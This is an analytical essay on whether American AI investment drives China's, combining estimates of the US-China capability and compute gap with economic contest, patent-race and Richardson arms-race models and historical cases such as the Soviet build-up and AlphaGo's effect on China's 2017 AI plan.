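# Does the leader of an AI race set its rivals' pace? Investment and response between the United States and China

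## What it means for a leader to set the pace

The United States and China have the two largest AI industries. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable systems, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI release systems of similar ability some months later. A common belief is that the leading country sets the pace for both. On this view, American investment prompts Chinese investment, and if the United States eased off, China would too. If so, one country could change the speed of AI development everywhere. *America First*, an August 2026 essay by mtslive, suggests that if Chinese progress is "indexed" to American progress, slowing American models might slow everyone's without a treaty.

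The belief that the leader sets the pace combines three claims. The effort claim is that when the leader puts more into AI, in money, computing power, skilled people or political priority, its followers do too. The progress claim is that when the leader's AI improves faster, its followers' AI also improves faster, whatever they spend. The restraint claim is that if the leader slows down, that will slow its followers.

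Any one of the effort, progress and restraint claims can be true while the other two are false. For example, a follower lab may have already spent its entire fixed budget when the leader doubles its effort and publishes how its new model works. The lab cannot spend more, so the effort claim is false, but it copies the method and finishes its next model half a year early, so the progress claim is true. If the leader then stops, the lab carries on using the method, so the restraint claim is false. If the lab's government instead sends more money whenever the leader increases its effort, but the lab cannot buy more chips, only the effort claim is true. If the lab copies nothing and is already working as hard as it can, but its directors would slow down if the leader did, only the restraint claim is true.

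People often argue for restraint by citing evidence that a leader's effort or progress speeds up its rivals. That argument works only if the leader can slow its rivals by slowing down as well as it can speed them up by speeding up, and this may not be true. A discovery stays public after the discoverer stops work, and a follower that sees the leader stop may see a chance to overtake it.

### Models, chips and copying

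A frontier model is at or near the highest level of general ability at its time. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that a developer needs to train a model and run it for users.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or "weights", so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Most top American models are closed, and customers pay for access. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, found that most Chinese labs publish their weights.

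Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, calls it a standard technique. The dispute is over labs that get the outputs through fake accounts or disguised connections.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. The United States restricted such sales to China in October 2022 and again in 2023. Distillation, which means training one model on another's output, is partly a way around these limits. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese organisations train domestic models on the output of American ones and so offset the shortage of chips. The finding comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

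### The American lead in late 2026

At the end of 2026, a reasonable estimate of the United States' lead over China in general model ability is four to eight months, though published estimates range more widely.

The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. By that index, every frontier model from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a similar gap, with DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026).

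When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios summed up the reaction in the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that the model had scored 32.2% on a test of hacking skill on which the top American models averaged 76.2%. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had closed some of that gap by autumn. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that the October release performed about as well on simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported a lag of only 93 days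 on another index. But in late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned that the gap could widen to nine months.

Some of this disagreement is about subject matter, as the hacking scores show, but much more of it comes from the units. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and by October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%. These percentages are differences in test scores rather than lengths of time, and a follower might take a fortnight or a year to make up 3%.

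The date of the snapshot matters too, because the gap shrinks when a Chinese lab releases a model and grows again when an American lab does. On the Epoch index, as SCSP read it, the gap was about three points in January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, and about nine that November. A later comparison put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158, a gap of five points. There was a similar shift on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked the model fourth in the world, and 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, cited the firm's forecast that publishing the model's weights would leave the best open model three points behind the best closed one. By 4 December, EconoTimes put it 11 to 12 points behind. Either new American models or changes to the test must account for most of the difference.

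Even when analysts agree on models' scores, they have to convert the difference into months. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three ways to do this. Suppose a Chinese model released in October scores a little above the best American model of May and a little below the best of August. Measuring from the May model gives a gap of five months, which is too long because the Chinese model is better than that one. The gap from the August model is two months, which is too short. The third method fits a smooth trend line through each country's releases and measures the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method but acknowledges that it hides sudden breaks in the trend, and Kimi K3 may be one. None of the three methods accounts for models that a lab has built but not released.

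The American lead in compute is much larger, and it is growing. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the United States had taken 72% of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022, and 78% in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, puts China's share at about 10% by performance and 18% by number of chips. The two Chinese figures differ because Chinese firms depend on weaker chips. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through Taiwan for packaging, so Epoch's researchers worked mainly from customs records and may have missed some chips that China makes for itself. Still, their estimate broadly matches other counts, such as *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026), which found three Chinese sites in the world's top 60.

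China can be only half a year behind the United States with a seventh of the computing power because, as RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued, benchmark scores and total compute measure different things. Benchmarks compare individual models, while compute also determines how many experiments a lab can run and how many customers it can serve. China's shortage of compute limits both. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* estimated that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in a single year than the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Chinese labs make up part of the difference through efficiency. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who testified to Congress in April, gave the example of "mixture-of-experts" designs, which use only a fraction of a model's parameters for each piece of text and so get the capacity of a large model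 at a lower running cost.

None of these figures settles the restraint claim. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, point out that assessing an American slowdown requires knowing what the gap would become if the United States slowed. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part (domestic compute, talent and data) and a part that comes from the United States through routes such as smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers. The size of the present gap doesn't show how large each part is. If the American part is large, a seven-month gap might persist through a slowdown, but if it is small, China could close the gap in about seven months.

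### Who thinks what

The view that China follows the American lead has strong support in Washington. Fedasiuk (2026) puts it in the title of *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models. People who share the view can draw opposite lessons from it: Fedasiuk wants to stop the freeriding, while mtslive sees the same dependence as a reason to ask whether the United States could slow the field by itself.

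Others think that each side drives the other. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, describe a security dilemma, in which a state sees its rival's defensive preparations as a threat and responds with its own, confirming the rival's fears. They also think that published papers, copied outputs and departing staff carry a leader's advances to its competitors, and that this happens in both directions. News reports from 2026 readily show the follower influencing the leader. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that Chinese advances had increased the pressure on American companies and left American AI policymakers facing an important choice.

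As their title suggests, Arbel and Tokson also partly share the more sceptical view that the race is largely an American story about China. On this view, American officials announce a race, act on the announcement, and may thereby produce the rival they described. Chan supplies evidence for this view from the Chinese side. By Chan's account, Chinese policymakers want to spread useful AI through factories, hospitals and government offices, rather than reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most of the work people do. They would have reason to spread useful AI even if the United States did not exist. Such reasons are a country's own motives. Chan does note that some Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about AGI much as American firms do.

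These camps disagree partly about how much a lead matters. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect AI to take over AI research. They think the leader's advantage would then compound, so that even a small head start could become permanent military superiority. A government that believes this has to answer every move its rival makes, while one that thinks of AI as a tool for industry loses little by being seven months late and has only a weak reason to change its plans in response to an American surge. China's response therefore depends a good deal on what its leaders believe, which outsiders know less well than they know what American leaders say.

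### Telling a response from a coincidence

Two countries can invest in the same technology at the same time without either one affecting the other's investment. Four questions help to tell whether one is influencing the other.

If a leader sets the pace, its rival's move must come after its own, but that order alone doesn't prove that one caused the other. OpenAI released o1, the first of its "reasoning" models, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach, four months later. DeepSeek may already have been well on its way when o1 came out, because four months is a short time in which to start and finish such a model, and Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that researchers had long suspected the approach would work.

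One piece of evidence that a rival prompted a decision is that the people who made it said so. American politicians constantly cite China. The White House gave its 2025 AI plan the title "Winning the Race", and Senators Ted Cruz and Chuck Schumer, from opposite parties, have both invoked China. But people can also cite China to defend policies they want for other reasons. Arbel and Tokson quote the head of a technology trade group who defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws as "important in the race against China", though the group's members would have welcomed the ban anyway. A stated reason is therefore stronger evidence when the speaker gains nothing by giving it. We can learn little from silence, because a government that keeps its reasoning private will look unmoved by its rival whether it is or not.

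The response coefficient measures how strongly a leader sets the pace. It is the amount a follower's effort changes when the leader's effort changes by one unit. A coefficient near zero would mean that China invests for its own reasons, and a large one would mean that it responds to American effort. The measurement can mislead in two ways. Both countries may be reacting to the same commercial opportunity, in which case their spending will rise together even if neither influences the other. And a follower that wants to respond but cannot buy the chips will seem unresponsive.

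Finally, a follower's response to the leader has to be separated from what the follower had already planned. China published its national AI plan in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. Its drive for self-sufficiency in chips is older. Chan traces it through the founding of the chipmaker SMIC in 2000 and a 2014 plan to lead every major part of the industry by 2030, and then says that American restrictions, first on the telecoms company Huawei and later on AI chips in general, kicked the effort "into high gear". Only that acceleration counts as a response to Washington, and its size has to be estimated because nobody can observe how fast China would have gone without the restrictions.

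## What models of races predict about a follower's effort

Economists' simplest model of a contest counts against the restraint claim, because a competitor that is already behind does best to put in less effort when the leader puts in more, and more when the leader puts in less. Models in which the rivals watch each other over time give other answers, and the arms-race theory that came out of the First World War gives yet another. The models disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about a few things, such as whether the prize has a fixed value, whether a follower can overtake, and whether both competitors can win.

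### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose two competitors want the same prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of all the effort that the two put in. The leader puts in x and the follower y, so the follower wins with probability y/(x + y). If the prize is worth V to the follower and each unit of effort costs it c, the follower's expected profit is

Vy/(x + y) − cy

Each extra unit of effort improves the follower's odds by less than the one before. The follower should therefore keep adding effort until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in. A small extra unit brings in Vx/(x + y)², so the follower stops where Vx/(x + y)² = c. Solving that for y gives its best reply to any effort by the leader:

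y = √(Vx/c) − x

With a prize of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the formula gives these replies:

| Leader's effort (x) | Follower's best reply (y) | Total effort | Follower's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 30 | 70% |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| 64 | 16 | 80 | 20% |
| 81 | 9 | 90 | 10% |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The follower tries hardest when both sides' effort is 25. As the leader's effort rises above 25, each unit of the follower's effort becomes worth less, so the follower cuts back, and it stays out once the leader's effort reaches 100.

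The response coefficient is the slope of the formula, (y − x)/(2x), which is negative for whoever is behind and positive for whoever is ahead. When the leader's effort is 64 and the follower's is 16, the follower's coefficient is −0.375, so the follower adds about three-eighths of a unit for each unit the leader gives up. If the leader eases off from 81 to 64, the follower's effort rises from 9 to 16 and its chance of winning doubles. Their combined effort still falls from 90 to 80, so the leader's slowdown does slow the field a little. But to bring the follower below 16 by slowing down, a leader at 64 would have to cut its effort to less than 4, and it would lose the lead long before that.

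If both sides had the same costs, they would settle at 25 each, where neither could gain by moving away. They settle further apart when one has an advantage. If the leader's unit cost is a quarter of the follower's, the leader settles at 64 and the follower at 16. If it is a ninth, they settle at 81 and 9.

Dixit (1987), in *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, modelled a contest in which one side can commit to a level of effort before the other chooses. The follower, which is the weaker side, puts in less effort as the leader puts in more, while the leader puts in more as the follower does. A leader that commits first therefore puts in more than it would if both chose at once, because the extra effort discourages the follower. A follower that commits first puts in less, to avoid provoking the leader. In the example where the leader has a quarter of the follower's costs, a leader that moves first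 commits 100 instead of 64, and the follower gives up. A follower that moves first commits only about 6 instead of 16, and the leader responds with about 44 instead of 64. The follower then wins less often, but it saves more than it loses. In this model, restraint by one side brings restraint from the other only when the follower holds back first.

People in a laboratory behave somewhat like this. In Shogren and Baik's *Favorites and Underdogs* (1992), favourites who moved first did overcommit, and underdogs often chose the best reply. The players also used up significantly more of the prize's value than theory predicts for players who choose at the same time.

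The formula holds V fixed, so the follower learns nothing about the prize from watching the leader. For AI this is hard to believe. Suppose a leader's effort of 64 produces results that convince the follower the prize is worth 225 rather than 100. Its best reply rises from 16 to √(225 × 64) − 64, which is 56. A much smaller increase in the follower's estimate would be enough to cancel the discouraging effect of the leader's extra effort. When the leader goes from 25 to 64, the follower will stay at 25 if its estimate of the prize rises by about 24%.

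A change of mind like this is also hard to undo. If the leader cuts its effort from 64 back to 25, a follower that believes the prize is worth 225 cuts its own only from 56 to 50, which is still twice its effort when the leader was first at 25.

V and c enter the formula only as a ratio, so halving the follower's unit cost has the same effect as doubling the prize. Either change raises the follower's effort from 16 to 49 when the leader's effort is 64. A leader could therefore raise its follower's effort by publishing a method that makes everyone's research cheaper, even if nobody's view of the prize changes.

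The prize may also be worth more to one side than to the other. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, cites the "life-dinner principle" of the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs, which says that a rabbit has more at stake in a chase than the fox because the rabbit could lose its life and the fox only its dinner. A government that believes its survival is at stake will put in more effort than its costs and odds alone would suggest.

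### Races that unfold over time

Research takes years, and rivals can watch each other and change their plans as they go. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues compared three versions of a race between two firms for one patent to work out when a firm that falls behind should carry on.

In the first version, neither firm can overtake the other, because both work at the same fixed speed and a firm that starts a day late stays a day behind. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends on its experience, meaning the total time it has spent on research. Research would be profitable for one firm alone, but both would lose money if they kept going until one made the discovery. Under these conditions, any head start, however small, makes the follower quit immediately.

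The argument works backwards from late in the race. The leading firm will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival, and from then on it will never stop. The follower, which has not reached that point, would lose money by continuing, so it would leave. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so the follower saves its money by leaving then, even though it might have made the discovery first by luck. Economists call this ε-preemption, after the mathematical symbol for a very small quantity.

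The second version splits the research into two stages. A firm must make a preliminary invention before it can work on the final one, and luck affects how long that takes. A follower may finish the first stage before the leader does, which makes it the favourite and can drive the old leader out. This possibility of leapfrogging can keep the follower in the race. A follower that can never become the favourite will quit even if its chance of winning is almost even, while one that can may stay despite worse odds.

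A change of method in AI may work like a new stage of the race, because experience with the old method then counts for less. The move to reasoning models in late 2024 may be an example. DeepSeek had much less computing power than OpenAI, but it could try the new approach without first repeating everything OpenAI had done with earlier models.

In the third version, progress doesn't depend on luck, and a firm sees its rival's move only after each period ends. In each period a firm can stay where it is, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. Firms that are level take two steps per period, at least once the finish is close enough. A firm that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

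When the gap is one step, neither firm can safely be predictable. Suppose the prize is worth 100, a single step costs 5, a two-step sprint costs 20, and the leader is one step from the finish. If the leader always took the single step, the follower would sprint and draw level. If the leader always sprinted, the follower would give up, and the leader would waste money by sprinting. In the only stable outcome, both firms choose at random, with the leader sprinting 60% of the time and the follower sprinting 30% of the time and otherwise quitting.

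Shortening the delay before the firms see each other's work helps the leader, because a follower then gives up at a smaller gap. With no delay, a firm stays in the race only if it is level with its rival. Secrecy therefore keeps the race going in this model, and AI companies do keep their unreleased models secret. A larger prize has less effect here than in the simple contest. It makes a firm one step behind compete over more of the race, but it doesn't affect whether a firm two steps behind competes.

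The follower drops out because it is too far behind, and the leader then slows down because it no longer has to hurry. An observer might think that the two had agreed to reduce their effort. If the leader slowed first, while the follower was still within reach, the follower would catch up.

A follower can reduce its effort without dropping out entirely. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, followed up their 1985 work on preemption with a model in which luck affects progress and rivals respond to each other's progress. In their model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro, in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, got a similar result from a two-stage race, in which both firms work harder once the follower catches up.

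Effort peaks when rivals are level because one more success then does the most to change who will win, by turning an even race into a lead. When one side is far ahead, another step by either side hardly affects the odds, so neither has much reason to work for it. The leader still tries harder than the follower because its next success may decide the race, whereas the follower's would only draw it level, where both sides have to try hardest.

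If this is right, a leader that slows down and lets the gap close should expect its follower to speed up. But the prediction did poorly when Zizzo tested the Harris and Vickers model in a laboratory experiment, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were slightly behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. Level players did invest more near the end of the race, but players in general invested more as they progressed. Players often kept trying when, according to the theory, they should have given up.

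### Richardson's equations

Arms-race theory begins from the opposite assumption, that more weapons on one side lead to more on the other. Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served with an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to write down the causes of war as equations. His model, which he published in 1919, describes the arms of two countries, x and y, by how fast they grow:

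dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x is the leader and y is the follower. In the second equation, l measures how strongly the follower reacts to the leader's arms. The term with b represents what Richardson called fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more their cost holds it back. The constant h is a push that does not depend on the rival's arms. Richardson thought of it as grievance, but for AI it can stand for the follower's own motives, such as economic growth.

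The follower's arms stop changing when lx − by + h = 0, which means that

y = (l/b)x + h/b

If the leader changes its level permanently, the follower's level eventually moves by l/b for each unit of the change. This ratio is the long-run response coefficient. With l = 0.3 and b = 1, a permanent cut of 100 by the leader eventually leads the follower to cut 30.

The follower's own motives set a floor on its spending. If h is 200 and the leader spends 500, the follower settles at 350. If the leader then cuts to 400, the follower settles at 320, and if the leader gave up altogether, the follower would still spend 200. The follower also takes time to adjust. If time in the model is measured in years, the follower will have cut its spending by about 19 after one year and 26 after two, so measuring the response after one year would give a coefficient of 0.19 instead of 0.3.

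The leader also reacts to the follower, through k, and this makes the response larger. Suppose k is also 0.3, a is 1, and the leader's own motive g falls by 100. The leader cuts, the follower cuts in reply, and the leader then cuts further. The leader ends up down by 110 and the follower by 33. With these numbers the reactions die away, but if kl is greater than ab, they grow instead, and both sides' arms can increase without limit.

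The restraint claim is true in Richardson's model and mostly false in the contest model. They differ only because Richardson assumed that l is positive, which the mathematics does not require. Smith quotes Richardson as saying that the equations show "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The follower in the contest model instead weighs its options and concludes that catching up is not worth the money.

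Some governments have followed a rule that looks like one of Richardson's equations. Before the First World War, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Under that policy, Britain had to add one battleship for each one that either of those navies added, a response coefficient of one. Britain was the leader, so here the leader was responding to its followers.

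The coefficient is much harder to find when a government has not announced it. Richardson found that the military spending of the two European alliances grew exponentially from 1908 to 1914, and took this as support for the model. But Smith explains that spending on both sides would also grow exponentially if each country's arms industry were pushing up that country's military budget, or if both sides were reacting to a third country. Even a good estimate of b would be hard to interpret, because the same term could stand for exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves towards a target it has already chosen.

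### Tests on drug companies and disk drives

The best evidence on whether firms react to each other's research spending comes from the drug industry. For *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) persuaded 10 major drug companies to share internal records covering more than 17 years. The records listed spending by research programme, so the economists could compare what firms spent looking for the same kind of drug. They studied only the search for promising compounds, not clinical trials. People often cite the drug industry as a classic case of racing, so if followers respond to leaders anywhere, they should do so there.

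The firms' investments were very weakly correlated, and the correlation disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson accounted for technological opportunity, meaning how promising a field looked to everyone at the time. Changes in one firm's spending had no visible connection with changes in another's. The best predictor of a firm's spending on a programme was its own previous spending on it.

When a rival's research went well, a drug company's research tended to become more productive too. Cockburn and Henderson attribute this to knowledge spreading between firms. In a winner-take-all race, a rival's discovery should instead leave less for everyone else to find. The evidence from drug companies therefore supports the progress claim much more than the effort claim.

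Cockburn and Henderson do not conclude that the firms ignored each other, because some theoretical models of strategic rivalry also produce uncorrelated spending. The lack of correlation does count against a simple tit-for-tat, in which a firm raises its budget whenever its rival does.

In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, by contrast, Lerner (1997) found that disk drive makers trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. Lerner chose the industry because it was well suited to detecting races. The result fits work by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which a leader that invents a better product mostly replaces its own sales, while a follower that does so can take sales from everyone. The study controlled for technological opportunity, shortages of finance, and firms entering and leaving the business. The pattern was weaker where there were many new entrants or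 where firms made drives for their own machines, settings in which rivalry should matter less.

That last detail makes it more likely that Lerner was observing a real response to competitors, though not a response to the leader's effort. Lerner found that firms that were behind tended to innovate more, and a firm could be trying to catch up whether the leader had just doubled or halved its budget. The finding does cast doubt on the idea that followers become discouraged, at least in an industry where each new product reopened the competition.

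### The Soviet build-up

The best-known evidence against the restraint claim comes from Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary. In the *DOD FY80 Annual Rpt*, sent to Congress in January 1979, Brown wrote that the Soviet Union had raised its defence budget both when American budgets rose and when they fell. Soviet military effort had grown every year for more than 15 years, by over 3% a year at American prices. American spending had dropped during part of that time, and in the early 1970s the basic budget was 15% lower in real terms than before the escalation in Vietnam. The American navy shrank while the Soviet navy grew. Brown saw no historical evidence that the Soviets would respond to American restraint with their own, except under specific agreements that each side could verify.

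People usually quote a punchier version. In *Engineer Memoirs*, a US Army oral history, it ends "When we cut, they built even more". The speaker's evidence is that the United States stopped at 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets went on to 1,600. If the Soviets built even more because America cut, the response coefficient was negative, as it is for the follower in the contest. Brown's report supports only a coefficient near zero. Brown described Soviet programmes as "substantially insensitive" to American ones and pointed out that they had grown roughly in line with the Soviet economy, which suggests that the Soviets were acting mostly on their own motives.

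Brown was asking Congress for a budget increase of about 3% in real terms, so the argument was convenient. His inference also has a problem. In the Richardson example, the follower settles at 350 when the leader spends 500. If the follower has reached only 250 when the leader cuts to 400, its resting point drops to 320, but it keeps building because it is still 70 short. An observer sees one side cut and the other grow, as Brown did, even though the response coefficient is 0.3.

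The Soviets may have been in that position. According to the same report, Nikita Khrushchev had reduced the ground forces after Stalin's death, and a substantial part of later Soviet investment must have gone into making up for those years. But the build-up lasted fifteen years, so catching up can explain all of it only if the Soviets adjusted very slowly. They also had other rivals. Brown reported that as much as a quarter of their ground and tactical air forces were stationed on the border with China.

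Statistical studies haven't settled the matter. Researchers, many of them writing during the Cold War, fitted Richardson's equations to the yearly military spending of rival states to see whether one side's arms helped predict the other's. According to Smith, there is limited evidence for any stable relationship of this kind. A country's own arms in one year are usually a very strong predictor of its arms the next. The estimates also change with the exchange rate, the measure of arms and the other variables included, so a determined researcher can keep trying different choices until they get the result they expected. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, whom Smith quotes, thought the whole action-reaction account "at least highly dubious, if not completely false".

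India and Pakistan are a partial exception. Their spending from 1962 to 1997 looked like a stable process of action and reaction, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers.

### What does not carry over to AI

A firm drops out of a patent race because second place pays nothing. But a Chinese model seven months behind the best American one can still run a factory's software or earn money from customers, and Chan's account of Chinese policy suggests that such uses are most of what Beijing wants from AI. In the first Fudenberg model, quitting makes sense only if the race is unprofitable when two compete. As long as there is enough business for both countries, an American surge should discourage Chinese labs much less than the contest formula implies. The two-step rule fits badly for the same reason, and Chinese labs have stayed in the race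 despite being behind for years.

A government also has less freedom to quit than a firm has. If it thinks its rival's lead threatens its security, the value of catching up, V, grows with the gap instead of staying fixed. Richardson's assumption of a positive l looks most reasonable in this case. It would apply to the parts of the Chinese state that worry about American power, and much less to a company like Alibaba selling cloud services. All these models treat China as one player, but the same American breakthrough could alarm a ministry and discourage an investor. A single response coefficient for the country combines these reactions and may hide both.

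The patent-race models also leave out copying. In them, each firm has to build up its own experience, and a follower learns only how far ahead the leader is. AI followers learn much more than that. The drug companies are a better guide here, since they learned from each other's results without matching each other's budgets. The models' equations describe effort rather than progress, so they can't be used to estimate how much Chinese labs gain from learning this way.

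In the models, a competitor can also put in as much effort as it wants. A shortage of chips can hide a Chinese lab's response to an American slowdown as well as to a surge. Suppose the lab wants to put in 56 units of effort but can get chips for only 30. If American restraint reduced what it wanted from 56 to 50, it would still put in 30. Export controls could therefore keep Chinese effort from falling in response to American restraint, even if Chinese managers were paying close attention to it.

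The contest formula and Richardson's brakes both assume that further investment brings smaller gains, which may also be untrue of AI. Smith cites an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that Richardson's approach fails for weapons with increasing returns, where each addition is worth more than the last. Two rivals could then settle at either a high or a low level of arms. An agreement might move them from the high level to the low one, but a small cut by one side could not. AI would have increasing returns if it took over AI research, as adherents of the dominance doctrine expect. The older models also leave out any danger that falls on both sides at once, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds it.

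Even if Richardson's equations were the right ones for AI, their coefficients would be hard to estimate. Decades of military budgets did not produce a stable estimate of l/b for most pairs of rivals, and the estimate for India and Pakistan stopped holding when the technology changed. The United States and China have competed seriously in AI for about ten years, which gives only about ten annual figures for each country, and the release of ChatGPT in the middle of that period may have changed how they respond to each other.

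## How a leader's breakthrough prompts rivals to invest

In March 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, a board game played in China for thousands of years. DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, had built the program. Sixteen months later China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist in Beijing, wrote in an essay for the Asia Society that AlphaGo's victories became China's "Sputnik Moment". Sputnik, the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957, alarmed the United States into founding NASA and racing to the moon. Americans made the same comparison about their own country when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025.

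A success like AlphaGo's can raise a rival's effort in four steps. First, it shows that the achievement is possible. In 2014, according to Quartz, people still thought a program that could beat the best Go players was a decade away.

Second, the success raises the rival's estimate of the prize. Suppose a follower thinks a technology would be worth 500 if it worked, but gives it only a 20% chance. The prize V in the contest formula is then 100. If the leader's demonstration raises the follower's estimate to 45%, V becomes 225. In the contest example, the same increase more than tripled the follower's effort.

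Third, the breakthrough gives people inside the rival state who already wanted money for the technology a new argument for funding it. Fourth, they can copy the leader's published methods and policies, which saves time and reassures cautious superiors.

Each step should leave different evidence. If AlphaGo changed minds, officials who had neglected AI should have started to fund it. If it mainly helped advocates, proposals from before 2016 should suddenly have been funded. If Beijing copied an American plan, the two countries' documents should look alike.

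### The evidence that AlphaGo mattered

The most direct testimony comes from two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI. They told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had a profound impact on Chinese politicians and opened the way for new funding. AI Business also ran the story, as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). The professors were well placed to know and gained no publicity, since they did not give their names, but any AI researcher benefits when governments think AI is urgent.

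AlphaGo's second famous victory, over the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China in late May 2017, came too late to have prompted the plan, although people often mention it too. At most, it helped win support for a plan that officials had nearly finished. The State Council completed the document only six weeks later, on 8 July, according to the notice in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), and Premier Li Keqiang had already put AI into the government's annual work report that spring.

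*Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level seminars that China's People's Liberation Army also held after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. The army's strategists saw that AlphaGo could plan in a game resembling war, and concluded that AI might one day help commanders make decisions.

But military planners were also reacting to American policy. They closely followed the Pentagon's "Third Offset" strategy, which sought to regain a military advantage through AI, robotics and related technologies. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, quotes Wang Li of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, who wrote that the United States had adopted the strategy to widen its lead and that China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang's company sells military electronics, so it stood to benefit if the government agreed. Still, his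 argument was about American intentions, and he could have made it without AlphaGo's success.

Newsweek (2019) reported that private investors put $4.5 billion into Chinese AI in the five years to 2017, and that in 2017 China received 48% of the world's AI venture funding, passing the United States for the first time. These figures can't show how much of the money AlphaGo attracted, because about three of the five years came before the match and a country's share in a single year can depend on a few large deals.

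### Did China copy the American plan?

In October 2016, between the two Go matches, President Obama's National Science and Technology Council released a general survey of AI, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), and a research strategy, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The strategy listed AlphaGo's victory as a milestone, alongside the defeat of human champions at chess in 1997. A further report, from the Executive Office of the President, dealt with jobs.

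Elsa Kania, who helped translate the Chinese plan into English, thought that these American documents "were seemingly the impetus" for it. Metz (2018) quoted her in *As China marches forward on artificial intelligence, US is silent* and also found the Chinese and American documents remarkably similar. Kania was judging from published texts and the order of events, which are not enough to prove that the American documents prompted the plan.

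The texts do cover many of the same subjects:

| Subject | American reports, October 2016 | Chinese plan, July 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Remain a world leader | Catch up by 2020 and lead by 2030 |
| Money | $1.1 billion of unclassified federal research in 2015, with a steady increase recommended | No total, but public money to attract private capital |
| Research | Long-term, risky work that companies neglect | Basic theory, and also chips, robots, vehicles and other products |
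| People | Study what workforce the field needs | New AI degrees and institutes, school courses, recruitment of scientists from abroad |
| Data and testing | Shared public datasets, standards and benchmarks | Public data libraries, standard test data and open-source platforms |
| Ethics and safety | Research on ethical and legal effects, and on making AI reliable and explainable | Laws, ethical codes and supervision to keep AI "controllable" |
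| Armed forces | Use autonomy in weapons in line with humanitarian law | Use civilian advances in military command and equipment |
| Other countries | Monitor their progress | Seize the initiative in a "new focus of international competition" |

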